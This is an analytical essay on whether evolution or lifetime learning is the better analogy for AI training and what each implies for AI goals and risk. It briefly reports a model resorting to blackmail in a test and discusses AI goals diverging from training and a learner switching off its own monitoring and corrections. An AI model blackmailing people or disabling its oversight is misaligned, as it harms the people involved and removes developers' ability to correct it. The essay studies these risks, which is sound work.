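Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely more heavily on the comparison between evolution and AI training in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would have been hard to predict that people would love ice cream just from knowing that evolution selected for reproduction. Yudkowsky and Soares think it will be just as hard to predict what a powerful AI system will want, and they call its preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". The book's online supplement accepts that evolution and AI training differ. But *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*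 says that both blindly adjust internal parameters to produce a required outward behaviour, and *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* argues that AI developers are in the role of natural selection rather than that of an engineer designing a machine from first principles.

The second page also predicts trouble from any method of growing a superintelligence, even one with no parallel in biology. If so, the warning doesn't depend on a close match between evolution and AI training. But evolution is then weaker evidence for the warning, because one example is not enough to support a claim about every way of growing a mind.

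### Learning within a lifetime

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes a different match in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities.) He compares evolution to engineers, the genome to the code they write, a lifetime of learning to training, and an adult to the trained system. In his account, inherited circuits in the brain calculate rewards and a general learning algorithm learns from them, much as a network learns from the reward its developers chose.

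Byrnes expects people to design AGI's learning algorithm. He argues that automated search works best for algorithms that take little compute to run and are extremely complicated, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, he says, take a lot of compute and rest on a few simple principles. When he wrote this, GPT-3 was OpenAI's newest language model, and he could say that people had invented every learning algorithm his readers had heard of. Oh and colleagues later used a program to find a new update rule, which weakens his argument but does not refute his forecast, since people still designed the networks and the search.

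In 2022 Alex Turner and Quintin Pope likewise treated the way people form values from reward as the relevant evidence. One advantage is that every person is a separate case, whereas human evolution happened only once.

The choice between the two comparisons depends partly on how much of an adult's mind the genes specify. Byrnes, answering CuriousApe11's forum question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), wrote that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, including its reward function. He contrasted this with the view of Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who give lifetime learning a smaller role, and placed Yudkowsky and Soares closer to them. The evidence from animals and people is mixed. Rats seem to inherit a readiness to connect tastes with illness, but people develop a brain circuit for reading only by learning to read.

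*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) uses the lifetime comparison to argue for the optimistic conclusion that training should have predictable results. Its reason is that evolution can influence behaviour only through genes, while human learning and gradient descent both change the network that produces the behaviour. For example, a child who grows up in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to agree.

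That example is favourable because everyone around the child teaches the same lesson and the child's views are tested in the same culture. Pupils praised for agreeing with a teacher may learn only to please. Byrnes expects very difficult problems with a system's inner goals whether AGI comes from an evolution-like search or from human design, so one can prefer the lifetime comparison without being optimistic.

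Barnett and colleagues also think that AI developers train a network, whereas evolution trained an algorithm that then trains a network. This distinction is less clear for learned learners. Gradient descent sets the weights of an agent like AdA directly, but what the agent does in a new task also depends on what it learns there. The comparison with evolution therefore fits better as AI systems do more of their learning during use.

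### Culture and the sharp left turn

Human abilities grew slowly for millions of years and then very quickly. Some writers expect AI to take a similar "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly outgrow the methods that kept it safe. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human jump had a cause that is absent from AI training.

A brain that made two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. Pope says that in most species nearly all this learning disappears when the animal dies, and evolution then makes one small change to the genes. Human culture let some of the learning survive. Even if only one part in 10,000 did, culture would accumulate knowledge roughly 100,000 times faster than evolution. AI developers have no comparable speedup available, because they already use most of their computing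 power to train one large model instead of millions of short-lived learners.

Passing on knowledge explains much of the human jump, but other animals, such as guppies, also pass on some learning. So it was not enough by itself, and the jump may also have required language or a few especially useful ideas. If we don't know which, we can't be confident that AI has no equivalent.

Language models also have a bottleneck of their own, since clearing a model's input erases what it has learned in context. Models could preserve some of it by writing instructions for their successors. Pope could reply that there is less to gain this way, because a model already has most of its knowledge from training, while people inherited no knowledge of farming from evolution. That difference makes a jump as large as the human one less likely, but smaller ones are still possible. Pope accepts that AI could still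 advance very fast if AI systems did AI research or sought out their own training data.

He goes too far in concluding that forecasters have no reason to mention evolution. If human abilities had grown steadily and people had cared mainly about having descendants, optimists could fairly have cited that history. So the actual history must count at least slightly against them, unless we are certain that its causes are absent from AI.

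### Comparing them point by point

Each side's comparison fits AI training in some respects:

| | Evolution and the brain | Learning within a lifetime | Training a typical AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outer process sets | Genes, which give the wiring in outline | Individual synapses | Every weight |
| How often it corrects the learner | Once a generation | Continually | After each batch of examples, until training ends |
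| Where the reward comes from | Differences in survival and reproduction | Inherited circuits in the same brain | Developers and their programs |
| What still learns during use | Synapses and activity | Synapses and activity | Activity |
| Whether the learner maintains itself | Yes | Yes | No |

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador called the limit behind the first row the genomic bottleneck. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so each letter holds 2 bits and the whole genome holds about 6 billion. Storing just one bit for each of the roughly 10^15 synapses in an adult brain would take more than 160,000 genomes. A small roundworm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections has room in its genome to list every connection. Identifying a neuron takes 9 bits, so listing both ends of every connection takes 7,000 × 18 = 126,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold about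 200 million.

Human genes must therefore supply rules for growing and adjusting a brain instead of a full wiring list. These rules can still specify a goal such as thirst, but abstract goals are harder. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a recent critique, points out that no set of genes could ensure that a person in any environment grows up wanting something as abstract as genetic fitness. Evolution's failure to do this is weak evidence that AI training will fail, because training adjusts the weights directly.

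However, access to every weight helps only if the training examples expose the mistake. While every door in the maze is red, the two learners can make the same moves and earn the same reward, so the reward can't steer gradient descent toward one or the other. To expose the difference, developers have to think of including a blue door.

AI training also makes corrections far more often than evolution does. Hattori and colleagues adjusted their networks' connections after every 500 choices, while on Pope's figures more than a billion brain updates pass between evolution's corrections. But in AI the corrections usually stop when training ends, so an agent with fixed weights that worked and learned in context for months would be in a situation closer to the human one.

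Developers can choose the reward and change it when they dislike the results. In this respect they resemble animal breeders more than natural selection. But breeders can still get side effects, as Mery and Kawecki did when they selected for better learning and also got less competitive larvae.

Buckman bases his comparison in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* partly on the fourth row. A network has separate phases of training and use, while human learning has no such division. Byrnes similarly says that a person whose brain stopped updating would be like an amnesiac. That may be true in a long conversation, but Hattori and colleagues' trained mice could still follow the better spout when plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex was blocked.

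Continual learning also affects what we can infer about AI from human behaviour. Pope points out that each person today learns afresh from modern experience, rather than finishing training in the ancestral environment and then entering the modern world. The popularity of ice cream and contraception therefore shows how the same kind of learner turns out differently after a different upbringing. For developers, this is better evidence about training a new model on new data with an old reward than about putting a finished model into an unfamiliar situation.

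### Pain as a check on learning

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, uses the evolutionary case more constructively. It describes many systems as having a fast inner process, which learns efficiently from a signal that may be misleading, and a slow outer process, which learns inefficiently from what finally matters. For a company, the outer signal is bankruptcy. Bankruptcy provides only one bit of information about what may be billions of decisions, so managers can't learn from it which decisions were wrong. But it eventually removes companies whose internal measures of success no longer track profit.

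Gwern's example from AI is a population of 30 agents that DeepMind trained to play capture the flag. Within each game, an agent learned from the points it got for events such as taking a flag. Between games, a slower process replaced agents that did badly with copies of better ones, and changed the copies in ways that included how many points they got for each event. If an agent learned to collect points while its team lost, this slower process would eventually replace it.

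Gwern's biological example is pain. The surgeon Paul Brand tried to build a painless warning system for patients who had lost feeling through leprosy or diabetes. His gloves and socks measured pressure and heat and warned of danger, but patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When the developers added electric shocks, patients switched off the device, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again. Gwern concludes that pain has to hurt, and has to be hard to turn off, because it makes people take the condition of their skin, muscles and joints into account when they plan. We can decide to bear pain for a good enough reason, but it remains a reason to stop.

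Pain is an inherited stand-in for injury and death, which remain the final test. It is not literally an outer process, because it acts within seconds and can be wrong, as it is in chronic pain. Pope can accept this and still say that evolution lets the brain learn without supervision, because he counts inborn rewards as part of the inner process. So he and Gwern differ mainly over where the boundary between the inner and outer processes lies.

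Brand's patients are good evidence for a narrower point, that a learner able to switch off its own corrections will sometimes do so. This is a reason to keep an AI system's reward and monitoring out of its control. The comparison is hard to take further for two reasons. First, a typical model has no body whose condition could constantly test its plans, and it doesn't deteriorate when it fails. Its developers may withdraw it, but then the company is doing the checking. Second, an outer process like Gwern's works by letting some learners fail, which is acceptable with 30 simulated players but much less so with one system that millions of people use.

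### Three separate conclusions

The biological case could support three conclusions about AI, namely that learned learners can arise, that their goals can differ from what shaped them, and that they are agents. The evidence is best for the first. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, another page from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding it. But the first conclusion no longer depends on this precedent, because engineers have watched networks learn new tasks with their weights frozen. The brain is still useful evidence that such learning could become as broad as a person's. That evidence is incomplete, since people's synapses also keep changing, and nobody knows how much of their ability would remain if those changes stopped.

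The brain also shows that goals can diverge from what shaped them, both in evolution and in learning. Evolution gave rats a taste for sweetness that makes them work for saccharin, and learning from reward gives animals habits that outlast the reward. Learning from reward is closer to AI training. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that a selected system can have goals other than the criterion that selected it, but argues that evolution is evidence for little more than that. It adds that people have not diverged completely, because many of them want there to be future people like themselves. That is fair, though few men donate sperm at every opportunity, as a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would.

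Neither level shows how often training will produce a harmful goal, which Yudkowsky and Soares need to know to justify "vanishingly unlikely". That evidence has to come from AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement lists cases such as a model that resorted to blackmail in a test. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail is a human kind of misbehaviour, so it doesn't support the theory that AI systems have alien drives. They are right about the theory, but a human motive can still be one the developers did not want, so the case is some evidence of divergence.

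Evidence from the brain gives the least support to the conclusion that learned learners are agents. People are both, but they may be agents for some other reason. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that an agent has to maintain itself, which a typical AI model does not do, however well it learns. Butlin holds that it is enough to have learned to act for the sake of later rewards. By that standard, some networks are agents even though they learn nothing new during use. The practical danger does not depend on whether a learner is an agent, because the learner that seeks red things will go to the wrong place in a maze with blue doors either way.
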